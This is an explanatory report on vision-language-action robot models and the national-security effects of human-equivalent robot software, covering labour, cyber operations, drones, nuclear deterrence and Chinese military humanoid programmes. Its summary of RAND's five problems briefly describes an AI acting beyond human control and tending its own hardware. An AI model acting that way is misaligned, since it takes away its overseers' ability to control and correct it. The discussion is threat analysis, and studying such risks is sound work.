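# General conversational and learning robots: national security implications and the possibility of secret state programmes

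## What is a general conversational and learning robot, and how near is one?

A general conversational and learning robot is a machine that understands and uses ordinary language, acts in the physical world and learns new tasks without being reprogrammed for each one. No existing robot fully meets this description. Laboratories and companies, many of them in the United States and China, have built robots with some of these abilities, which have improved quickly since 2025. Such robots matter to national security because a machine that could do most of what a person does would be as useful in a shipyard or a supply depot as in a kitchen, and because the first state to build one might prefer not to announce it.

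A conversational robot must understand requests outside a fixed set of commands. In *π0.7*, a paper from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested their robot with requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", which refers to a spoon without naming it. A learning robot can be shown or told how to do a new task and can do it from then on. A general robot can work even when the task, the room or its own arms differ from anything in its training.

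This technology is part of embodied AI, which means AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine. Embodied AI includes drones, self-driving cars, fixed robot arms and humanoid robots. A human shape does not prove ability. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) point out in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that some humanoids do little more than sit at a reception desk and wave at visitors. They treat embodied AI as a spectrum with no clear threshold. They place the Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Chinese firm UBTech that can change its own batteries, at the lower end. The far end would be a fully autonomous machine with a constantly updated picture of the world, which in their judgment neither China nor the West had achieved.

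### Software and bodies

The software and the body need separate treatment because the software can be copied at almost no cost, while every new body must be manufactured. The software is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match many examples. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Running the model means giving it new inputs without changing the weights. Training and running both require compute, which is processing capacity measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. If the developer lets anyone download and adapt the weights, the model is called open-weight.

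π0.7 gives a sense of the scale. It has about 5 billion weights, which at two bytes apiece come to 10 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. Ai and colleagues did not start from nothing, either: most of the network began as Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Some robot software also runs without any link to a data centre. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a version of Google DeepMind's model that works on the robot itself with no internet connection, so the weights travel with the machine.

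Robot bodies take longer to produce than software and are more expensive. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute for China studies, puts China's output of humanoids in 2025 at 12,800, about 90 per cent of the world total, compared with an annual production of 556,000 industrial robots. The average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly €36,000 to €62,500). Three German and Japanese firms supply 90 per cent of the ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. A state that obtained excellent robot software could install it in every suitable machine it owned within days, but would have to wait years for more machines.

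Moving software from one robot to another still takes some work because arms differ in length, weight and number of joints. Parada reports that the on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output movements for a robot.

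Engineers begin with a vision-language model, which has been trained on large amounts of pictures and text and can answer questions about a photograph. It can recognise a mug and state that mugs go in cupboards, but it cannot move anything. Human operators then steer a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands, and annotators label the purpose of each stretch of movement. Further training on these recordings adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a high probability to what the operators did. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(a | o, c), where π is the probability that the model assigns to *a*, the next stretch of movement, given *o*, the recent images and joint positions, and *c*, the instruction. The model learns by imitating the operators, so engineers do not have to write explicit rules about mugs or cupboards.

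The model outputs a short sequence of movements, known as an action chunk. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, which is one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the action expert, produces each chunk by refining random numbers into a smooth trajectory in five passes. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the model then predicts a new chunk from new images, so the arm gets a corrected plan two or three times a second. Ai and colleagues trained the model to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

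A second of motion is no use to a robot that has to clean a bedroom, so many designs put a slower planning stage on top. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper on an earlier Physical Intelligence model, had the network first name a subtask in words, such as "pick up pillow", and then predict movements for that subtask alone. The probability splits into two factors:

P(movement, subtask | images, task) = P(subtask | images, task) × P(movement | images, subtask)

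The first factor draws on general knowledge, much of it from the web, and the second on recordings of robots moving. In π0.5, one network does both jobs but runs the planning step less often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* divides them between an embodied-reasoning model, which talks to people, plans and tracks progress, and an action model, which controls the motors. Researchers often call the slow part System 2 and the fast part System 1, after psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thought.

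Imitation is limited because a model that copies its operators also copies their mistakes. Reinforcement learning, or trial and error, goes further by having the robot attempt a task many times and strengthening whatever led to success. Physical Intelligence had used this method to produce specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues then trained π0.7 on recordings of the specialists, clumsy demonstrations and failures. They labelled the recordings with speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and at run time they asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. The generalist π0.7 matched the specialists, and on box building and the harder laundry tasks it completed more successful attempts per hour.

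The labels mattered a good deal. The team trained eight versions on a laundry task, using the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and then all of them, each with and without labels. Performance kept rising as worse recordings were added with labels, but adding data without labels could make the robot worse. This is encouraging for anyone who runs many robots, because almost all the data a working robot produces is of mixed quality.

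Pooling data from different kinds of robot can improve a model's performance. About 400 hours of the training data for π0.5 came from mobile robots doing household chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as fixed arms, other types of laboratory robot and the web. When Black and colleagues left out the recordings from other robots, performance fell significantly. A fleet whose machines all run one model can also pool data. Each machine can add its recordings to a common store, and the next set of weights can be sent to all of them. Pooling across companies is harder, according to MERICS, because robot data are scarce and hardware and software lack common standards. Chinese authorities have responded with large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that coordinate data for start-ups.

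In all this learning, the weights change when engineers retrain the model and stay fixed while the robot works. π0.7 comes closest to learning in the everyday sense through coaching. Its training data included no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, and it failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but a person could talk it through the job step by step. Ai and colleagues then trained the planning part on the coach's instructions, with no new recordings of movements, and the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with the coach. They repeated this with several other tasks. This is a real case of teaching by conversation, though the robot still needed a training run before it could do the job without the coach.

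### What the robots managed in tests

The fairest tests put a robot somewhere new. Black and colleagues tested robots running the π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in its training data. The tasks were to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They scored each trial by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored about half, and averaged the scores over ten trials per task in each home. The robots succeeded consistently at jobs lasting two to five minutes. A companion experiment in mock homes varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance generally improved with more locations, and at 104 it was similar to that of a model trained in the test homes. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with a spill hidden behind the robot's own arm, and one drawer was opened and closed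 several times while the robot was putting things away.

A year later, π0.7 attempted 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and followed clearly more of the instructions than π0.5 did. Its most striking result was folding shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the team had collected no shirt-folding data. The team had collected that data mostly on light two-armed robots with a different reach and grip. π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent of the time on the heavy arms, while ten experienced operators, also new to folding shirts on them, managed 80.6 per cent by remote control.

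The near-tie is only with people working through a clumsy machine; a person folding a shirt by hand would rarely fail. Physical Intelligence also ran the tests on its own product. Ai and colleagues report two further limits. Success often exceeds 90 per cent on tasks from the training data but falls to between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and the dataset is so large that they cannot be certain which tasks are truly new. At 80 per cent per task, a robot would complete five tasks in a row about one time in three, if failures are independent and nobody steps in.

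Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, extends control from the arms to the whole humanoid. In Parada's example, the Apollo 2 robot responds to one spoken sentence about a watering can by walking to a table, picking up the can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. Her announcement gives no success rates. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* relays some from other news outlets: 92 per cent for unscrewing a light bulb, 44 per cent for tying a rubbish bag and 40 per cent for sealing a ziplock bag. Without the number of trials, these figures are only a rough guide, but the order is believable because a light bulb is rigid and turns one way, while a plastic bag changes shape whenever anything touches it.

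The same pattern appears in a very different experiment. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots, from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model controlled the robots with no robot-specific training or demonstrations. People wrote it background notes on details such as joint limits and camera positions and, for some robots, where to grasp an object. Trials normally had a one-hour limit. An operator kept a hand on the emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome.

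| Task | Successes / trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 / 18 |
| Humanoid turns, walks to a target and stops | 3 / 3 |
| Humanoid picks up and drops an object | 2 / 3 |
| Folding cloth (one arm) | 2 / 4 |
| Navigating and searching (wheeled robot) | 9 / 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 / 11 |

Most of these samples are tiny. At 95 per cent confidence, 17 successes in 18 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76 per cent, and 11 straight failures with a rate as high as about 24 per cent. Even so, the gap in success rates between placing a block and inserting a plug is too wide to be due to chance. In one episode, a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the stem could not see the vase's mouth. The model moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the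 flower. Imitation seldom teaches this ability, because human operators see the scene directly and so rarely make such a move in their demonstrations.

### Fast progress in reasoning, slower progress in hands

GPT-6 Astra matters here because nobody built it for robots. In March 2025, Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* that the problem-solving abilities of Google's general models had stayed largely in the digital realm. A month later, Black and colleagues tried GPT-4, then a two-year-old general model, as the planner for their household robot. It did worse than every other planner they compared, including all versions of their own.

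By October 2026 the positions had reversed on at least one benchmark. RoboDojo is a simulated set of manipulation tasks, many of which need precise work with two arms. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a success rate of 6.9 per cent for π0.5 after extra training on the benchmark, and 15.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra working directly. The rate rose to 54.2 per cent when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra approved or amended them, using notes Astra had made from the demonstrations. With such notes and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra alone reached 81.9 per cent. The two papers are eighteen months apart and used different tests, so the reversal doesn't show exactly how fast the technology is improving, but it does show that improvements in general models now carry over to robots even when nobody is working towards that.

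Astra is slow. A RoboDojo task allows between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion under the standard limit, but Astra spent 55 minutes computing on average. The simulator pauses while Astra computes, but a robot's real surroundings can change in that time. On the real humanoid, computation took up about 90 per cent of each run, and one attempt to move an object took over an hour.

Longer attempts also strain the hardware. One robot hand stalled under load and heated to 62 °C, which interrupted its task. A wheeled robot's torso overheated, ending both attempts to collect flowers. A simulated robot can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, but by then a real one may have dropped the object, triggered a safety stop or overheated a motor. Walker S2's battery change addresses only one limit on endurance.

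Purpose-built models are much faster but still not fast. In its product launch post, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google promises multi-step work without "stop-and-think" pauses, but The Next Web describes robots that still pause over moves a person makes without thinking. Parada herself concedes that the humanoids have to get faster and that human-level dexterity is still to come.

Factory work is a harder test of robots than a demonstration. MERICS quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese plants are "only half as efficient as humans", although he has a commercial interest in giving a higher figure. They mostly work in small trials on limited jobs such as sorting or inspection. They struggle with assembling cables and inserting small parts, the kind of work Astra failed at in all 11 attempts with a plug. MERICS also warns that the robots in videos of dancing and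 kickboxing are seldom acting autonomously, because engineers have usually programmed the routine or an operator is steering. Outside observers can easily mistake these videos for evidence of general ability.

### What is still missing, and why forecasts differ

Human-equivalent robot software would do most tasks that a competent adult can do, through a suitable body or a computer. In October 2026, robots fall short of this standard in more than their fingers and motors.

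A robot has to detect whether it has succeeded, which Google calls one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Astra treated a mug as hanging on its peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. A robot must also keep track of everything else it has started. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated flat with a continuously running clock. The robot opened the refrigerator to put away milk, moved on to carrying fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. Asked for breakfast, it watched an egg set and correctly chose to turn off the burner, but the burner was switched off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. The team had only a handful of such episodes and offers them as illustrations, but they are still informative because a ten-year-old would have remembered to close the refrigerator.

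Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told reporters that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. In the Astra trials, the model carried nothing it learned in one simulated test over to the next. Human help also made a large difference. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three grasps unaided but succeeded in all three after a person wrote out the basic grips.

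Forecasts of human-level AI range from a few years to several decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Some count software that can do a competent adult's desk work, which requires no robotics. They will name earlier dates than forecasters who expect the same system to do physical work, such as wiring a fuse box. Because embodied AI is a spectrum, two people can agree on every test result and still give different years.

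They also disagree about what is holding robots back. If it is mainly a lack of intelligence, the date depends on progress in general models, and the rise from GPT-4's last place to Astra's lead suggests an early one. If robots mainly lack experience of the physical world, the date depends on how many are out collecting it, and the country that builds the most robots would have an advantage. The gains from 3 homes to 104 support this view, as does the fact that Astra's notes from demonstrations helped less as tasks differed more from those demonstrated. The main limit may instead be hardware, in which case better software would only bring robots sooner to problems such as hot motors and fingers that cannot feel a plug.

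Specialists disagree about the current state of the field. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* concludes that the model has "largely crossed the threshold of embodied competence" but not the threshold of practical use. Rao calls true dexterity a distant goal. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer allow that progress could level off. They also report the opposing view of Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua University, that machines will reach the full range of human abilities only by acting in the physical world. On his view, a forecast for human-level AI is also a forecast for capable robots.

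The test results support an early date much more strongly for software that can talk and plan than for the whole robot. GPT-4 was the worst planner in one test, and eighteen months later Astra beat a purpose-built robot model in another. However, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra's cost and running time are far too high for commercial use, even on simple tasks. The results show no comparable jump for robot hands, which succeeded 40 per cent of the time with a ziplock bag and in none of 11 attempts with a plug. Parada gives no year for human-level dexterity.

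## How could human-equivalent robot software add to a state's power?

Human-equivalent robot software would give a state a trained worker that it could copy. A country's strength is partly limited by how many people it can train, employ and send into danger, and those numbers change slowly. Copying the software would ease that limit first in offices and later in factories and armies, because each copy doing physical work would also need a robot body.

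The effects would reach well beyond weapons. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude. Inventors developed it for merchant shipping, but it also brought distant countries within reach of European navies.

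### Copying a trained worker

Each new welder or tax inspector takes years to train. Training a model is also slow and expensive, but it happens once. After that, adding a worker requires only the compute to run another copy, and engineers can give every copy new skills or knowledge by updating its weights.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent, at the touch of a button. Mitre, who works at the American research organisation RAND, was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with human-level or better ability across a wide range of mental tasks. AGI needs no body, so it corresponds to the part of human-equivalent robot software that would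 do desk work.

A rough calculation shows where such a number could come from. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips available | 100,000 |
| Output of one chip | 1,000 tokens a second |
| Output of one software worker | 50 tokens a second |
| Working week of the software | 168 hours |
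| Working week of a person | 40 hours |

Together the chips produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for 2 million workers at once:

100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000,000

Because the software never goes home, those 2 million workers would fill 8.4 million full-time posts:

2,000,000 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8,400,000

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each worker needed 500 tokens a second, because hard problems take long chains of reasoning, the total would fall from 8.4 million posts to 840,000. The output of a chip is just as uncertain. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, and that in a day these could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written, even with the most sophisticated reasoning models. If "several" means five and the world has 130 million books of 100,000 tokens each, a chip produces about 150 tokens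 a second instead of 1,000, and the original 8.4 million posts fall to about 1.3 million.

People would also have to check the work. If one reviewer could supervise 20 full-time software posts (another assumption), 8.4 million posts would need 420,000 reviewers. The state would have to recruit and train them in the usual way. A state also does not control every chip on its territory. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how fast a country can produce tokens of a given quality and how long it would need to redirect its chips to a national purpose in an emergency.

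Robot bodies are far scarcer than copies of the software. The MERICS figures for China imply that the world made roughly 14,000 humanoids in 2025. At that rate, building 2 million would take more than 140 years, but if production doubled every year, the total would pass 2 million in the eighth year. Even if all 14,000 worked around the clock as well as people do, they would fill about 59,000 posts, less than a twentieth of the 1.3 million posts in the lower estimate for one group of chips.

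### Factories, and robots that build robots

In industry, better software would let factories use robots for jobs that now need people. Output would then depend less on the size of the workforce, and the state could tax more output or buy more goods, including ships and shells. Employers already want such machines. A 2025 Hudson Institute report, *Embodied AI: How the US Can Beat China to the Next Tech Frontier*, cites a worldwide shortage of three million lorry drivers in 2024.

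Growth could become much faster if robots built more robots. Suppose one robot takes 2,000 hours of labour to make, including its parts, and robots can do all of that labour as well as people, each spending 100 hours a week on it. Each robot would then do enough work in 20 weeks to make another. The number of robots would double about every 14 weeks (ln 2 × 20), and 1,000 robots would become more than 13,000 in a year.

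Labour is only one input, however, and production can grow only as fast as the scarcest input allows. If the three firms that supply most of the ball screws for robots expanded by 20 per cent a year, robot production could soon grow no faster than that, even with plenty of robots to do the assembly. Robots might learn to make ball screws too, but then the shortage would move to grinding machines, special steel or mines. Chip supply could be limited in the same way. According to the Hudson Institute, China refines 99.9 per cent of the world's dysprosium, which goes into capacitors for Nvidia's AI chips, so an American workforce of software copies would depend partly on a material that China could withhold.

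Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI, a research institute, in which world productivity doubles in three years, provided that a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far is enough for AGI. But in February 2026 they wrote that the enormous output of American chips had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them. They compare this to the first electrified factories, which used electricity only to replace a central mechanical engine.

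### Weapons and scientific research

Software that speeds up research could shift the military balance even without a large workforce of robots. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Navies would then have a century's worth of advances by 2040. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. Before the last of them was first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

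A tenfold gain is hard to reach, because research also involves making and testing things. If thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If thinking is half the work of a project, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. For a tenfold gain, AI has to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work. Robots that could mix samples, run instruments and cut metal for a prototype would let a state speed up more of the project by adding copies, though they could not shorten a season of sea trials.

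Specialists disagree about whether AI will accelerate science, and by how much. Microsoft's chief executive has set a goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow research by producing good predictions from wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use. Pruet and colleagues, who quote both, think the case for acceleration is getting stronger but concede that there are very few measurements. In their example, AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that would make better submarine detectors, but no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

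### Cyber operations and intelligence

Nearly all the work in a cyber operation can be done at a desk. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it, get into the target's network and stay unnoticed. Mitre's million programmers could look for flaws in thousands of systems at once. His extreme case is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

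Defenders can also use copied programmers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, recommends cyber resilience as one of several military uses of AI. ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, explains the reasoning. At present an attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect them all, but AI that writes better code would remove many flaws before anyone installed the program. However, an intruder who took over the AI security system would gain access to the whole network. A fleet of robots with identical weights would have a similar weakness, because an attack that worked on one might work on all of them.

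Many critical systems are also air-gapped, meaning they are physically separate from any outside network. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) sees no reliable way for AI to cross an air gap. Weisiger also points out that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. That record is reassuring about human attackers, but it is weaker evidence about what millions of more skilful AI attackers could do working without rest.

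An intelligence agency could run enough copies of an AI analyst to read everything it collects. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could also infer secrets that nobody has leaked. It might work out roughly what ministers said in private from other evidence about how they behave. It might also rediscover technical secrets, as civilian researchers did with public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had discovered years earlier but not disclosed.

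Extra analysts cannot find information that the data do not contain, and opponents can spoil the data. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. ScienceBlog reports that RAND expects AI to make deception more systematic, with software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements. The RAND team also notes that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a commander can often act on a good but imperfect answer, which makes this limit less serious.

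According to Steckler, image-recognition software raised the number of targets that the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the air campaign in Iran, or about 340 a day. If both figures refer to the same kind of target, analysis was no longer the main limit on the bombing. Steckler judges that the faster strikes have not led to strategic success.

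### Soldiers, supplies and casualties

An army is limited by how many people it can recruit and train, and by how long its country will accept losses. Human-equivalent software could ease all of these limits. Russia and Ukraine, for example, produce millions of unmanned vehicles a year, but Steckler reports that every one still needs at least one human pilot and that many need a crew. Software pilots could be copied to each drone, which would remove this limit, provided the software can run on board. But the best object-detection models that run on small on-board computers perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, and reasoning models decide far too slowly for battle.

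Large numbers count for a great deal in combat. In a model from the First World War known as Lanchester's square law, everyone on one side can shoot at everyone on the other, so a force's strength equals its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog gives an example based on RAND's analysis, in which 300 excellent autonomous fighter jets meet 950 simple drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone:

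Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with about 300 left, which is the square root of the difference. They could also cost less. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental American XQ-58. At those prices, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets. The square law leaves out reinforcements and terrain, and real commanders try hard not to send their whole force into range at once.

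The example favours cheap machines, which need not look like people. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of expendable unmanned systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. A human shape is more useful in places built for people. The Hudson Institute quotes Chinese military writers who expect humanoids to take over complex tasks from soldiers, attack in large groups and draw fire away from human troops. One Chinese analyst calls the risk of losses in street fighting the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan. The expectations for humanoids are untested, and Hudson, which wants the United States to beat China in robotics, may be inclined to quote the most ambitious ones.

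Robots will probably take on supply work before street fighting, since most warehouses and repair shops are behind the front and a dropped crate rarely kills anyone. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals with PLA ties, along with official media, and found frequent interest in AI for inventories, transport and maintenance. Software can already plan deliveries, but a person or a robot has to load the lorry and change its engine.

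Fewer human losses could make leaders more willing to fight. If fewer soldiers die, fewer voters or officials object, and it becomes politically easier to start or prolong a war. Security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned of this and spoke of "riskless warfare". The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, likewise judged that uncrewed systems were changing how combatants weigh risk and cost (SCSP, 2024). The argument is plausible, but it rests on interviews and reasoning, not on measurements of how leaders behave when machines replace troops. A small country defending itself with robots could also hold out longer without exhausting its population. However, robots at the front do not protect the cities behind them from retaliation.

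Weisiger expects that in a war between advanced armies, firepower would destroy any system that gave one side a large advantage, so a robot army that relied on AGI would need constant replacements. The supply of machines, rather than recruits, would then limit how long the state could keep fighting, and that supply would depend on the same ball screws and factories as its industry.

### Why armed forces may be slow to benefit

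Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an armed force unable to absorb AI is like a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, uses the US Army's new fitness test to suggest how long it could take to change the way an army fights. The Army began work on the test in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025. Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, from technical faults to oversight rules. He thinks a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of them, but American factories would still need alternatives to Chinese drone parts, and those alternatives do not yet exist.

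China's armed forces have similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers worry about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who understand too little about AI. Articles in military journals may not match what units do, but the people who write them have little reason to invent weaknesses.

General robots might avoid some of these barriers. A new weapon usually needs new training and doctrine, whereas a robot that takes spoken orders could drive existing lorries and fill in existing forms. It would still have to be reliable. Waymo's driverless cars have large sensors and batteries and work on familiar roads, yet they still call on remote human operators in difficult situations, and a battlefield is less predictable than a city street. Copying makes reliability more important, because every copy has the same blind spots. Weisiger expects enemies to look for such flaws,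 especially when an army first uses the software.

### RAND's five problems, with bodies added

Mitre's testimony draws on a February 2025 paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague. The paper divides the national security risks of AGI into five problems, all of which software alone could cause. Giving the software robot bodies would change some of these problems much more than others.

| Problem | What it means | What robot bodies would change |
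|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden capability gives the first state to get it a decisive advantage | Little for a cyber weapon, more for anything a state has to build and test |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes the sources of national power and so the global balance | The most: more labour, more factory output and expendable forces |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI teaches people without training to make dangerous weapons | Robots could do the skilled manual work as well |
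| Artificial entities | An AI acts independently, beyond human control | It could act outside computers and look after its own hardware |
| Instability | The race for AGI makes conflict more likely | Factories and robots would join chips and software in the race |

Systemic shifts depend on large-scale use. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. A state with a million robots running average software could therefore gain more than one with a thousand robots running excellent software.

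Skilled robots would be more dangerous in the hands of nonexperts. Mitre observes that knowing how to make a weapon of mass destruction is different from making one, and this gap now protects everyone. Robots with skilled hands would narrow the gap, but it remains wide because robots still fail at delicate jobs such as inserting a plug. Their clumsiness also limits what an AI beyond human control could do, since it would still need people to repair its power supply and replace its chips.

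### Would such software produce a decisive weapon?

The idea of wonder weapons has drawn the most disagreement, and the nuclear case shows why. The June 2026 AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. The attacker would have to destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons and stop the victim from launching them on warning of an attack. If the victim has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it rises to 82 per cent. AI could help the attacker because the chances are not really independent. One breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose every submarine at sea.

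*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer essay on the same subject by pimpale, estimates that a state would need two to five years to develop this capability once it had a sufficient lead in AI. That is fast for a weapons programme, but it could give the victim time to build more weapons or keep them on higher alert. The essay predicts that the attacker would adapt faster.

Weisiger thinks no rational leader would attempt such a strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. He is almost as doubtful about conventional wonder weapons, because troops scatter, take cover and give up ground to gain time, and opponents respond to each new device, as they did to drones in Ukraine with jamming and nets. Even a complete victory might not bring the political result the winner wanted. The United States failed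 in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power.

RAND's later work is closer to Weisiger's view than to the alarming version of Mitre's list. Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to reach it. None of these is a single decisive weapon. The evidence in ScienceBlog's summary includes the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. Under the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to match it, and the RAND team suspects that nine to one is about the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft is weak support for such a general conclusion, and the report presents its findings as preliminary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*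 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, focuses instead on the danger that states expecting an overwhelming advantage may race for it recklessly.

The disagreement is about whether finding will become easier than hiding, and whether the weaker side can respond in time, which depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Robot bodies matter mainly for the second question. Sensors, interceptors and decoys all have to be made in factories, so a state behind in software but ahead in manufacturing might still produce its countermeasures before the leader could build enough of the new weapon.

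## What are armed forces doing with humanoid and learning robots today?

China and the United States are both testing humanoid robots for military use, but most ground robots already in regular use in war run on wheels or tracks. The most detailed public account of the Chinese effort is a Reuters review by Baptista, published on 7 September 2026, of more than 100 Chinese records, including procurement notices, academic papers, patents and company materials. Baptista found no evidence that China has placed an armed humanoid in an operational unit of the PLA, the armed forces of the ruling Communist Party.

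### Chinese plans and purchases

Chinese military interest in humanoids increased in 2024, when two PLA institutions, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the Academy of Military Sciences, held a forum with a session on military uses. In June 2025 NUDT ran a robot competition. One event simulated infiltration behind enemy lines, and robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. Another simulated checking identities and patrolling a base.

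Two months later, researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an published a model of an urban assault. In the model, six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, joined two assault teams and helped ground troops clear an enemy-held building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment that they thought could exist between 2030 and 2035. They did not specify the robots' weapons, the rules for opening fire or what the robots would do if they met civilians, which are among the hardest questions in clearing a building. The paper is good evidence of what some PLA researchers want from robots, but not of what the robots can do.

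The purchases that Baptista found were small. In May 2025 the PLA invited bids to supply a humanoid robot, with installation and training. A notice that September, with an NUDT contact address, was for a humanoid's perception and "dexterous operation" system. Baptista could not establish whether anyone won either contract. In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for a system to gather and label training data for humanoids, including camera images, radar readings, movements and the kinds of terrain the robots could cross. This purchase is the most informative because vision-language-action models learn from labelled recordings. But at the prices MERICS gives, $300,000 would buy only four to seven average Chinese humanoids. Published notices also cover only the purchases the PLA is willing to advertise.

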